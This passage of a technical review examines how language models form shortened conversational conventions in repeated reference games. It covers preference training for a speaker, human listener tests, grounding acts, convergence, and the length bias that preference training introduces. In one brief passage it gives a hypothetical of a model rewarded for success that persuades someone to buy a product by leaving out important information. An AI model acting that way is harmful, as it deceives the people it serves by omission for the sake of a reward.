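Vaduguru and colleagues ran 500 such games with photographs and 400 with tangrams, which produced 72,000 descriptions in all. To make preference pairs, they took the shortest successful description in each trial as the preferred one and paired it with each description that was longer or that failed. For comparison, they also built pairs from success alone, where any description that worked is preferred to any that failed, and from length alone, where the shorter description is always preferred.

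Suppose that in one trial the descriptions have 12, 7, 4 and 2 words, and that all of them succeed except the one with 2 words. The three rules give these pairs, with each description identified by its length:

| Rule | Preferred over dispreferred | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Success and cost | 4 over 12, 4 over 7, 4 over 2 | 3 |
| Success alone | 12 over 2, 7 over 2, 4 over 2 | 3 |
| Cost alone | 7 over 12, 4 over 12, 4 over 7, 2 over 12, 2 over 7, 2 over 4 | 6 |

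Judging by success alone selects the longer description in every pair here, while judging by brevity alone selects the description that the listener misunderstood in half of them. The combined rule uses length only to choose among descriptions that work, so brevity can't make up for a wrong guess. The researchers also don't have to decide how many words a success is worth, as they would if they combined success and length in a single score.

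The rules also differ when all four descriptions succeed. Success alone then gives no pairs, while the combined rule still ranks the shortest first. But with four pictures, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a vague two-word description can succeed by chance and outrank a clear one of seven words.

The training method, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), is a relative of DPO. With x for the pictures, history and target, it uses the same gap between the preferred description u_w and the dispreferred one u_l, but without the factor β:

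h = log [π_θ(u_w | x) / π_ref(u_w | x)] − log [π_θ(u_l | x) / π_ref(u_l | x)]

The IPO loss is (h − 1/(2β))². DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, but IPO's starts to rise once h passes 1/(2β). Vaduguru and colleagues set β to 0.3, which in the standard form of the loss puts the target at about 1.67. At that point, the odds of the preferred description against the other are about 5.3 times what they were before training. A limit makes sense for these pairs because the dispreferred description is often a good one. In the example, the 7-word description worked, so training should make it less likely without ruling it out. Like DPO, though, IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement.

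### From single trials to whole games

The model learns to shorten its messages over a game even though none of these pairs compares a description with an earlier one of the same picture. It can learn this because each pair comes with its own history. At the start, there is no history, short descriptions often fail, and the shortest one that works may have seven words. Four trials later, the listener can look back at those seven words and the picture they referred to, and two of those words may be enough. Training therefore favours shorter messages when the history is longer. In a real game the history grows with every trial, so the messages shrink.

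The same process encourages stable wording. A speaker is more likely to succeed with two words from the old description than with two new ones, because the listener can find the old ones in the history.

This depends on a listener that uses the history properly. If it ignored the history, the same short descriptions would work equally well throughout, and the speaker would learn to be as brief in the first trial as in the last. A listener could also find an old description in the history and copy the letter that went with it, without looking at the pictures. Vaduguru and colleagues prevented this by showing the listener the pictures a second time in a new order. With the pictures shuffled, it guessed poorly at first, so they trained it on games they built from human captions.

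### Tests with human listeners

People recruited online then played as listeners, with pictures that were not in the speaker's training data. Each person played one game with the trained speaker and one with a comparison speaker, and saw the right answer after every guess. After exclusions, there were 63 photograph games and 60 tangram games with the trained speaker.

| Change over the game | Photographs | Tangrams |
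|---|---|---|
| Message length | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Listener's success | Up 15% or 16% | Up 27% |
| Listener's response by the fourth repetition | 52% faster | 35% faster |

The gain for photographs is 15% in the paper's abstract and 16% in its introduction, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusion. The results section reports only that success rose, and the abstract of the version published in July 2026 still has 15%. It is also unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases.

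The speaker's wording also became more stable. Its word novelty rate was low and fell during the game, even though shortening messages tends to raise that rate. In one game, the speaker settled on a label without the word "kites", which did not help to tell two of the photographs apart. In another, it first mentioned a tangram's "triangle tail" and later left the tail out. Like people, the speaker dropped function words faster than nouns, verbs and adjectives.

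By the last repetition, people responded faster to this speaker than to any of the comparison speakers. Vaduguru and colleagues take this as a sign that its messages were easier to interpret. But timing started when the message appeared, so some of the time saved must be reading time. Comparing short, stable labels with equally short labels that kept changing would separate ease of interpretation from reading time. The games with human speakers come close to this comparison but don't settle the question. Nine of the 30 people who described photographs kept changing their wording, and their listeners took longer to respond, but those speakers also wrote more.

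When asked, people who had seen photographs had no clear preference between the models they had played with, but those who had seen tangrams preferred the trained speaker to the version of Gemma it started from.

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B was one of the comparison speakers for photographs. Its messages did not get shorter, and it kept introducing new words. The trained speaker started from the pretrained version, so the two differ in more than the training on games. The result shows that a pretrained model can learn to form conventions from a few hundred simulated games, without seeing anyone shorten a description. It does not show whether the same training would work on a finished chat model, which may have learned a habit of being thorough that the training would have to undo.

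Vaduguru and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second pretrained model, Pixtral-12B, using GPT-5-mini as the listener. Pixtral's photograph descriptions shortened by about 13%, from 8.95 tokens to 7.74. They had not tuned the training settings for Pixtral as they had for Gemma, so the smaller effect may not reflect a limit of the model.

### Taking away success or cost

The speaker trained on success alone is the best evidence that penalizing words matters, because it started from the same model, played the same kind of games and learned by the same algorithm as the speaker trained on both. People understood it better, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. It had learned that repeating words is safe, so it repeated whole messages. The paper's introduction reports that this speaker's success rose over the game, but the results section reports no improvement.

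Vaduguru and colleagues used only model listeners to test the speaker that was trained solely to use fewer words. With photographs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell nearly to chance (25%). With tangrams, the messages were shorter, but the listener from the simulated games also did worse. People might have done a little better, but a speaker that isn't rewarded for being understood has no incentive to keep the words listeners need.

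Vaduguru and colleagues conclude from this that both the reward for success and the penalty on length are necessary. That is true of their method but not of every method. The models trained on television scripts also learned to shorten their messages, although no listener's choice affected their training. Their examples already showed which short phrases a person would use, whereas a model that has to find such phrases itself needs some other way to tell the good ones from the bad. Both kinds of training favour shorter phrases for things that have come up before, so the case for some penalty on length is stronger than the case for a reward based on a listener's choice.

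The penalty in these games counts only the speaker's words. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs thought that partners keep their joint effort low, which would include the time a listener spends working out a terse message. Success is also harder to define outside a game. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of a model that quickly persuades someone to buy a product by leaving out important information about it.

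### Brevity from a prompt and brevity from a listener

Jones and colleagues found that GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt was also brief, but it and its human partners still often misunderstood each other. The two results are compatible because the short labels were selected differently. GPT-5 was prompted to use fewer words as the game went on, whether or not its partner was following, whereas in the simulated games a short label became the preferred one only if a listener with the same history had just chosen the right picture.

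Vaduguru and colleagues also trained the simulated listener on human captions for the photographs and human descriptions of the tangrams. The speaker could not at first give different tangrams distinct descriptions, and its training on images used human descriptions too. The abstract's statement that the method needs "no additional human-produced data" therefore applies only to the simulated games, not to this earlier training.

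This may matter a good deal for the tangram results. Jones and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and people see the figures differently, but both models here had been trained on people's descriptions of them. Some of the speaker's success with human listeners could come from that training, and the reward may explain only why its messages got shorter. The comparison speaker for tangrams was also trained on such descriptions and did not become more efficient, which supports this explanation.

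The task was also easier than the one GPT-5 faced. There were four pictures instead of ten, and the model only spoke, as Jones and colleagues point out. It never had to understand a person's label, or replace its own description with one the person had proposed, which GPT-5 often failed to do. A reward for the speaker's success and brevity does not directly teach a model to follow someone else's wording. Researchers could test how much the training itself adds by putting GPT-5 with its humanlike prompt into the four-picture game, or by having the trained Gemma take turns with a person.

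### Rewards for single words, and training for both partners

A reinforcement learning study, *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, September 2026), supports the finding that rewarding success alone is not enough. Wright and Suhr trained an open model, Molmo-7B-D, to describe an object in a photograph. Each object came up only once, so the study does not test adaptation, but it compares several ways of rewarding a speaker.

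In the simplest version, a listener model reads the whole description and points at the picture, and every word earns the same reward if it points at the right object. Another version rewards each word separately. It uses a second listener, trained on eye-tracking records of people following spoken descriptions, to estimate where a person would look after each word. The reward for word t is the share of the original distance to the target that the word removes:

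r_t = (d(g_{t−1}) − d(g_t)) / d(g_0)

Here g_t is the point where the listener looks after word t, and d is the distance from that point to the target. Suppose the gaze starts 100 pixels from the target, the word "man" moves it to 60 pixels away, and "pink" moves it onto the target. The rewards for the two words are 0.4 and 0.6. Any further word gets a reward of zero, or a negative reward if it draws the gaze away.

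The table shows how people did with descriptions from some of these speakers.

| Speaker | Words | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 15.4 | 75.2% |
| Rewarded for the listener's final choice | 18.1 | 86.0% |
| Rewarded if the estimated gaze reaches the target at any point | 9.5 | 80.0% |
| Rewarded word by word, using estimated gaze | 4.0 | 75.5% |
| Rewarded word by word, using the ordinary listener | 4.4 | 73.9% |
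| People | 3.4 | 92.5% |

The reward for success made descriptions more accurate and longer, much as it had for Gemma, despite a different model, task and training algorithm. The word-by-word reward shortened them to about four words without penalizing length. Most of that reduction does not depend on gaze, since the ordinary listener produced nearly the same result when the researchers asked it to point again after every word. A penalty on words can therefore be indirect, and it may be enough to stop rewarding them once the listener has found the target.

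Brevity did not come with a large gain in understanding, however. The drop to 4.0 words and the rise in success to 80.0%, which appear together in the abstract, belong to two different speakers. The speaker that used 4.0 words was hardly more successful than Molmo had been before training. Wright and Suhr also found that training with gaze made descriptions less redundant but more often ambiguous.

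Rewarding the speaker does not train the listener. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes a way to train both, using small networks that develop their own symbols for objects. When an exchange succeeds, the speaker becomes more likely to use the same symbol again. When it fails, the speaker does not change, but the listener finds out which object the symbol stood for. The listener also learns to produce the speaker's symbol when its turn comes to speak. GPT-5 lacked this habit of reusing a partner's terms when it talked with people, but these networks are far simpler than language models, and their speakers learn from success without any reward for brevity.

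Two models that learn together may also end up with a code that only they can read. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), language-model agents keep a symbolic shorthand if it helps them solve problems correctly with fewer tokens. Both success and brevity count, but no person has to understand the shorthand, and it is often only partly interpretable. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) obtained efficient task languages through prompting alone and examined how hard they become for outsiders to follow.

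Vaduguru and colleagues avoided this problem by training their listener on human descriptions and then keeping it fixed, so a label that would puzzle most people was unlikely to be preferred. Training a model for both roles would need a similar safeguard, such as a partner model that does not change or regular games with people. None of these studies has trained a language model to take turns speaking and listening in a repeated reference game, with rewards for both success and brevity.

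## What instruction tuning and preference training change

The speaker in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* started from a pretrained model, while most of the models that failed to shorten their messages in other tests had gone through chat training. Pretraining may therefore teach some adaptation that instruction tuning or preference optimisation then removes. Chat training could also add adaptation or change its form.

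The effect of instruction tuning and preference training on adaptation depends on whether researchers measure grounding acts, convergence with the partner's last turn, or convention formation. For example, a model that repeats the user's last phrase in every reply converges strongly but may never settle on a shared label for an object.

In the two small models that researchers have measured at each training stage, preference optimisation made the timing of grounding acts less human-like. Tuned models converge less than pretrained ones on most measures, which often brings them closer to human levels. Researchers have not directly compared tuned and pretrained models on convention formation.

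### Grounding acts before and after tuning

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counted three kinds of grounding act. Speakers ask clarifying questions to check what their partner meant. For example, when a student claims to be something like the president of the class, the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" Speakers ask follow-up questions to learn more about something they have already understood. They use acknowledgements, such as "I see", to show understanding, and these count only if the message does nothing else.

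One study used 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, a model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then labelled the conversational acts in the human and model messages.

A model could ask plenty of questions at the wrong moments, so Shaikh and colleagues measured timing as well as frequency. They used Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

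κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of turns on which the model and the person agree about whether to use an act, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept to their usual rate but chose the turns at random. In the emotional support chats, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. With random timing, they would agree on about 67% of turns, mostly because neither would ask a follow-up question. Shaikh and colleagues report a κ of 0.12, which corresponds to agreement on about 71%. Two therapists who independently continued the same conversations had a κ of 0.36.

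Across all three collections, GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than human ones to contain a grounding act. In the support chats, 1.1% of its turns contained an acknowledgement, compared with 12.9% of people's, and it never asked a clarifying question. Part of the gap in acknowledgements comes from the definition, under which "I see" counts when a person sends it alone and waits, but "I understand" doesn't count when a model follows it with a paragraph of advice.

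OpenAI does not release GPT-3.5 at different stages of training, so Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, to separate the effects of each stage. They first tuned it on UltraChat, which contains synthetic instructional conversations, and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, which contains synthetic preferences. They tested ten checkpoints from each stage on the support chats. More supervised tuning had no detectable effect on agreement with people. Agreement on all three acts fell as DPO continued, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

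The DPO run started from the supervised checkpoint with the highest κ. A score chosen for being the highest tends to fall when researchers measure it again, even without further training. This could explain some of the drop at the start, but it less easily explains a decline that grows with the amount of training.

DPO had mixed effects on how often Mistral used grounding acts. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of turns, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, a change within the margin of error. According to the abstract, preference training reduces grounding acts, but in Mistral it more consistently made their timing less like people's.

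Shaikh and colleagues also tested the pretrained Llama 7B and versions of it that another team had trained on human feedback. The table shows how often each model used an act in the support chats, with κ in brackets. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a learned reward.

| Version of Llama 7B | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 15.6% (0.18) | 15.3% (0.23) | 3.0% (0.14) |
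| With supervised tuning | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| With supervised tuning and DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| With supervised tuning and PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |
| People | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.30) | 3.1% (0.48) |

The pretrained model asked clarifying questions about as often as people did, but rarely at the same moments. Supervised tuning changed little, though it modestly improved the timing of acknowledgements. Both forms of preference optimisation then lowered κ by about 40% on average. The figures for clarifying questions are the least certain because people rarely asked them, and the human κ for them is based on only four cases.

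The preference data suggest a reason. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of dispreferred ones. Shaikh and colleagues point out that judges in such comparisons evaluate one reply at a time. When a reply asks a question instead of answering, the judge never sees the better answer that the question might have led to.

If that is the cause, changing the comparisons should change the result. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that simulates later turns of a conversation and scores each clarifying question by whether the final answer is correct. DPO on those scores trains a model to ask only when it needs to. The same algorithm can therefore train a model to avoid questions or to ask them when needed, depending on what the comparisons reward.

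Shaikh and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge. With this prompt, the model asked follow-up questions in 42% of turns, 50% more often than people did. They describe the gain in agreement as minimal, but κ for follow-ups doubled to 0.26, the highest of any model they tested on the support chats. Agreement on clarifying questions did not improve.

Later work finds the same general shortage of questions. For instance, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found in logs of real use that assistants rarely ask for clarification and produce too many acknowledgements. But that finding does not come from comparing the same model before and after tuning. The evidence about the separate training stages still comes from two 7-billion-parameter models and should not be extended to GPT-5 or its successors.

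### Convergence with the partner's words

Tuning has a different effect on convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models, four from the Llama 3 family and four from Gemma 3, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues written for learners of English, taking over one speaker's part from the sixth turn.

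Blevins and colleagues measured how closely each reply resembled the other speaker's preceding turn. They compared the model's replies with two baselines, the human replies they had replaced and random lines from elsewhere in the same collection, which show how much two turns resemble each other by chance.

One measure compares how often the two turns use function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions. For each of nine classes of function words, the score is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the class's shares of the words in each turn. If articles make up 10% of the partner's words and 6% of the reply's, the score is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. A second measure is the overlap in proper nouns. A third, token novelty, is the share of words in the reply that did not appear in the partner's turn. It differs from the word novelty used in reference games, which compares a speaker's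 own successive descriptions.

The table averages the scores that Blevins and colleagues list for the eight pretrained and eight tuned models. Higher scores mean more convergence for function words and proper nouns, while lower scores mean more convergence for new words.

| Measure and collection | Random line | People | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words, everyday | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
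| Function words, film | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Function words, radio | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Proper nouns, everyday | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Proper nouns, film | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Proper nouns, radio | 1.0% | 25.8% | 12.1% | 20.3% |
| New words, everyday | 79% | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| New words, film | 79% | 76% | 66% | 70% |
| New words, radio | 59% | 59% | 50% | 63% |

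Pretrained models often converged toward their partner's language more than people did. Tuning reduced this excess, usually bringing the models' use of function words and new words closer to the human figures.

The exception is proper nouns, which tuned models repeated more than pretrained models did in all three collections. In the everyday and film dialogues, this put the tuned models well above the human level. In the radio interviews, where people repeat names often, it brought them closer to the human level. A chat model learns to address the user's request directly, which may lead it to name the thing the user has just mentioned.

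Blevins and colleagues also report strong convergence in length, but those figures are unreliable. Their appendix gives every model exactly the same length score for film scripts as for radio interviews, which suggests that one set of scores overwrote the other. The table therefore omits the length results.

A model can get a high convergence score without responding to its partner. The largest pretrained Llama used quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many") less than people did, by a similar margin whether or not its partner had just used one. Most turns contain no quantifier, so a model that rarely uses them will usually match its partner. Tuned Gemma models, by contrast, used conjunctions so often that they scored as less convergent, whatever their partners wrote.

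There is better evidence that the models took some account of who was speaking. People's replies resembled their own earlier turns more than their partner's, and on most measures the models' first replies followed the same pattern. Blevins and colleagues suggest that this comes from pretraining, which rewards text that stays consistent with what came before. Psychologists explain convergence in people by a wish to be understood or liked, but the pretraining explanation doesn't require one.

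### How tuned models can share more grammar but reuse less

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) applied a finer measure to the same models' replies in the everyday dialogues, one that breaks each sentence down into grammatical rules. For example, "The reader reviewed the paper" uses a rule that builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another that builds a noun phrase from an article and a noun. For each model, Eberstadt checked at 1,901 points in the dialogues which rules from the partner's turn the reply also used.

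Three comparisons between tuned and pretrained models seem to disagree. A ratio above 1 means that tuning raised the odds.

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Overlap with the partner's turn | 1.56 |
| Extra overlap with the partner's turn compared with an unrelated turn | 0.73 |
| Overlap with the partner's turn, for replies with the same number of rules | 0.60 |

A made-up example shows how all three can be true at once. Suppose the partner's turn and an unrelated turn from another conversation each contain 20 rules. A pretrained model writes a simple reply with 6 rules, of which 3 appear in the partner's turn and 1 in the unrelated turn. A tuned model writes a more elaborate reply with 12 rules, of which 4 appear in the partner's turn and 2 in the unrelated turn.

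The tuned reply shares 4 grammar rules with the partner's turn, and the pretrained reply shares 3. But the tuned reply also shares more rules with an unrelated turn, 2 against 1, because a reply with more grammar in it overlaps more with any text. The pretrained model's overlap is therefore three times as high with the real turn as with the unrelated one, while the tuned model's is only twice as high. Half of the rules in the pretrained reply came from the partner's turn, compared with a third of those in the tuned reply. So tuned models produce more grammar that happens to match, but pretrained models follow the partner's grammar more closely.

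The comparison with people fits what Blevins and colleagues found for words. Before any correction for size, all eight tuned models overlapped with the partner more than people did, and the pretrained models were close to people. When Eberstadt held the number of rules constant, every pretrained model overlapped more than people did, with odds 2.0 to 2.5 times as high. Five tuned models also overlapped more than people did, but by a smaller margin than the pretrained models, and the other three did not differ detectably from people.

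The third ratio describes the replies but does not isolate a cause, because tuning also changes how much a model writes. When Eberstadt kept only replies of lengths that both versions commonly produced, the ratio was still 0.66, so the reversal does not depend on unusually short or long replies. Some of the extra overlap may also come from the topic that the reply shares with the real preceding turn. Both studies limited replies to 40 tokens, which would have cut off tuned models' replies more often if those models tend to write more.

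Neither study shows which stage of chat training caused the change, because each compares a pretrained model with a finished one. They also don't test whether a model keeps using a partner's expression beyond the next reply. GPT-5 often failed to do so in Jones and colleagues' tangram games.

### Preference training and longer replies

Forming conversational conventions depends on shortening expressions, and preference training usually works against this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that both reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO systematically lengthen responses. People prefer longer responses, and reward models score them higher, even when quality is the same. If the preferred response in most pairs is the longer one, training makes long responses more likely in general.

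Another weakness of DPO is that the score it gives a response can grow with length alone. This score, r, is β times the sum of the changes in the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. If training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.05 and β is 0.1, a 100-token reply scores 0.5 and a 300-token reply scores 1.5, even though no part of the longer reply is better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that this score is only weakly related to length on the preference data used for training, but strongly related to it on responses that the trained model writes. A developer who checked only the training data could therefore miss the problem.

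How much preference training lengthens responses depends on who or what supplies the preferences. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote responses about 200 characters longer than a model trained to prefer a larger model's output over a smaller model's. In *BA-DPO* (2026), which used human comparisons, ordinary DPO lengthened responses at both model sizes tested. R-DPO, a variant that penalises length, undid 77% to 89% of the increase, but the resulting models then tended to favour the shorter response in the test pairs.

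Preference training does not have to lengthen responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared several methods that used a reward model built to counteract the preference for length. DPO, which uses the scores only to label one response better and the other worse, still showed the bias, but two methods that used the scores themselves did not. Developers can also add training pairs in which the shorter of two similarly good responses is marked as preferred. Wu and colleagues did this in 2024, and Vaduguru and colleagues did something similar for their speaker.

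A preference for long replies can more easily explain why a model's first description is long than why its fifth is just as long. A model could start at 70 words because raters like detail and still drop to 35 once its partner understood. Starting length and later shortening don't always go together. In the basket games with the implicit prompt, GPT-5.5 was briefer than GPT-5.2 from the start but also shortened only modestly.

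The single-reply comparisons that discourage questions might also explain why models don't shorten their descriptions as a conversation goes on. A judge who sees only one late reply may well prefer a full description to a two-word label, because the label makes sense only to someone who has followed the conversation. Researchers could test this by showing judges the same pair of replies with and without the earlier conversation.

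Models can also write long descriptions without chat training. Vaduguru and colleagues found that pretrained Gemma wrote very long messages, some of which did not describe the picture, until they put sample captions in its prompt. Even then, pretrained Pixtral often failed to stop writing, so they gave it a special end marker to copy.

### Predicting people as a history builds up

Researchers have also tested whether chat training makes models worse at predicting what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pretrained models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. They gave each model the game so far and compared the probability it assigned to each option with the person's choice. After removing pairs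 that gave unusable or uninformative predictions, they found that the pretrained version did better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

The result most relevant to adaptation is that pretrained models predicted players better than tuned models did when the players were reacting to what had already passed between them. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, the tuned version predicted better in 61 pairs and the pretrained version in 32. From the second round on, the pretrained version predicted better by 82 to 4. Negotiation and persuasion showed the same reversal. In games that people played only once, tuned versions predicted better by 57 to 14.

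The prompt format does not explain the difference. Pretrained models still won about five times as often as the tuned versions, whether both were given the same plain text or the chat format that only the tuned versions had been trained on.

This makes it more plausible that pretraining teaches models something about how people change over an interaction and that chat training makes that knowledge harder to bring out. But the evidence for conversation is indirect, because the models chose between two or three options and wrote nothing. Shapira and colleagues also attribute the result to raters rewarding fair and cooperative behaviour, which leads tuned models to underestimate how often people bluff or retaliate. Raters have no similar reason to disapprove of a short label, so this explanation does not apply to shortening without a further argument, such as the preference for length.

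Studies that use models to imitate human users have had similar results. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that simulated users trained from pretrained models were generally better than those trained from tuned ones. Those from pretrained models spread a request over several turns more realistically, were better at ending a conversation and wrote more like people. A preliminary test in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B resembled real users more closely before chat training than after, though only on a single writing task.

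*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that successive generations of pretrained Qwen models matched human behaviour better, while the difference between them and their tuned versions grew. Results from older tuned models could therefore understate how much chat training changes newer ones.

### The missing reference game

No published study appears to have compared the pretrained and tuned versions of one model in a repeated reference game under the same conditions. Without that comparison, researchers cannot say whether chat training removes a model's ability to form conventions or whether pretraining never taught it.

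Vaduguru and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of instruction tuning. Neither their instruction-tuned Gemma nor their comparison speaker without instruction tuning formed conventions, but the two also differed in other ways. Gemma described photographs and always used the most likely token, while the comparison speaker described tangrams and sampled from several tokens.

The unmodified pretrained Gemma was the speaker in the paper's simulated photograph games. Transcripts of those games could show whether a pretrained model shortens its messages without further training, but the paper does not report this.

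A model can still learn to refer back briefly after chat training, since Hua and colleagues taught this to models that were already instruction-tuned. They propose including their method in ordinary chat training, so that a model would learn this alongside its other skills.

A direct test could use the word game that Hua and colleagues designed to compare versions of one model released after pretraining, after supervised tuning and after preference optimisation. Each version should play in both plain text and chat format, as in the study by Shapira and colleagues, so that an unfamiliar format does not put any of them at a disadvantage. A sample game in the prompt could show the pretrained version what to do, provided that no item in it appeared twice, because a repeated item would demonstrate either shortening or copying.

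Researchers would have to sample several descriptions at each turn, because always picking the most likely token can hide a tendency to shorten them, and measure length, word novelty distance and the listener's accuracy together. If the pretrained version shortened and stabilised its descriptions while the later versions did not, the cause would be the training stage at which the behaviour disappeared. If no version did so, chat training could not have removed the behaviour.

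## Whether models understand a partner's shorthand better than they produce it

A model that keeps writing long descriptions may still understand a person's short ones. Hua and Artzi wrote in 2024 that models "may passively understand the evolving language of their interlocutor" without adapting their own. If so, training teaches models to follow a convention but not to start one. The experiments support this for GPT-4, though less strongly than its perfect scores in one version of the game suggest. GPT-5.2 showed no such advantage in understanding when it listened to people.

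### What a correct choice can show

Someone who reads "dirty truck" may pick the right photograph without knowing anything about the earlier conversation, because the phrase still describes the picture. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues measured how well people do this with tangrams. They showed newcomers, in random order, single exchanges from games other people had played. The newcomers chose the right figure from twelve options 62% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Labels from the last round were only a little harder to understand than descriptions from the first.

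Newcomers still benefited from seeing the history in order. For ten games with especially idiosyncratic labels, those who read the whole game in order had 2.24 times the odds of a correct choice as those who read it shuffled. The original players' odds were 4.35 times those of the newcomers who read in order. If someone reading a shuffled game got 60% right, these ratios would imply 77% for someone reading it in order and 94% for an original player. Boyce and colleagues caution that the original players may also have tried harder.

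A high score is therefore weak evidence that a listener is following a convention. The evidence would be stronger if the listener did worse without the partner's earlier messages, and if that drop grew as the partner's phrases got shorter.

### Four versions of the listening game

Hua and Artzi tested models as listeners on the same 54 human games they used for their speaker experiments. The model received the human speaker's messages in their original order, regardless of how well it was doing. After each message, it chose one of four pictures and then saw the right answer. The versions of the test differed in which pictures and how much history the model could see.

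| Version | What the model sees | GPT-4, first to last repetition | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All earlier trials, with the pictures shown again in a new order each time | 88.9% to 91.2% | IDEFICS fell from 46.8% to about chance (25%) |
| No history | Only the current pictures and message | 87.5% to 83.8% | Gemini 80.2% to 78.8%, LLaVA 72.7% to 71.3%, Claude 57.4% to 55.5%, IDEFICS flat at about 46% |
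| Pictures once | All earlier trials, with the pictures shown only at the start | Reached 100% | Claude reached 100%, and the others improved |
| No shuffling | All earlier trials, with the pictures shown again in the same order | Similar to "pictures once" | IDEFICS hardly improved |

The human listeners in the original games reached 99.54%, which is one mistake in 216 choices.

By the end of the standard game, the prompt contains 96 pictures. Gemini accepted at most 16, Claude 20 and LLaVA 4, so only GPT-4 and IDEFICS could play it. When Hua and Artzi asked IDEFICS to describe the picture with a given label, it did so easily with up to four pictures in the prompt but often described the wrong one when there were more. Its decline in the standard game is therefore poor evidence about conventions.

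We can estimate how much the history helped GPT-4 by comparing its results in the standard game and the version without history. In the last repetition, GPT-4 chose correctly 91.2% of the time with the history and 83.8% without it, a difference of 7.4 percentage points, or 16 of the 216 choices. In the first repetition, the difference was only 1.4 points. GPT-4 became less accurate as the speakers' phrases got shorter, but only when it didn't have the history. In the last repetition, the history prevented almost half of its mistakes, as we would expect if GPT-4 was using the earlier messages to interpret the shorthand.

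The effect is modest, however. If the choices were independent, a 95% interval for the 7.4 points would run from about 1 to 14. GPT-4's own improvement over the standard game was not statistically significant. The history may also have helped GPT-4 rule out pictures that had already come up, since each was the target once per repetition. Such elimination was possible from the first repetition, when the history helped little, but GPT-4 may have needed several repetitions to detect the pattern. A version that showed the earlier targets without the messages would separate the effect of elimination from that of the messages.

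### Matching a phrase to a label

The perfect scores come from the version in which the pictures appeared only once, which allows a shortcut. Suppose the history records that "dirty truck going to bridge" meant Image B. When the speaker later writes "dirty truck", a model can find the similar phrase in the history and answer "Image B" without using the picture. In the standard game, the same picture might now be Image D, so the model has to work out which picture the old phrase referred to and find it in the new order.

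Hua and Artzi ran three more versions to test for this shortcut. In one, they replaced every picture with a black rectangle. The models began at or below chance but improved as the game went on. In another, they put the pictures under the wrong labels from the start but still marked answers by the original labels, and the models improved again. Models can therefore learn to answer from the text alone.

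The remaining version tested whether they do so when the pictures are usable. The game was normal for five repetitions. In the sixth, Hua and Artzi showed the pictures again at every trial in a shuffled order but still counted the old labels as correct. A listener that relied only on the text would have kept its high score, while one that relied only on the pictures would have scored about 25%, because a random shuffle leaves a picture under its old label a quarter of the time.

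GPT-4's score fell from 99.5% to 27.3% and Claude's from 98.6% to 22.2%, both close to what a listener would score by following the pictures. IDEFICS's score fell only from 87.5% to 69.4%, about what a listener would score if it kept to the old label in roughly 60% of trials and followed the pictures in the rest.

Hua and Artzi conclude that GPT-4 and Claude did not rely too heavily on the text. The two models did abandon an old label when new pictures contradicted it. But the new pictures arrived just before the message, and a sensible listener would take them as a sign that the labels had changed. In the version with perfect scores, no new pictures appeared and the labels never conflicted with the existing ones, so both models could still have relied too heavily on the text there.

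The versions of the game with repeated pictures suggest that stable labels helped GPT-4. Its final score was about 9 points lower when the repeated pictures were shuffled. It did about as well when they reappeared in the same order as when it saw them only once, so the number of pictures did not cause the drop. Claude could not play the shuffled game, so its rise to 100% is weaker evidence that it understood a partner's convention.

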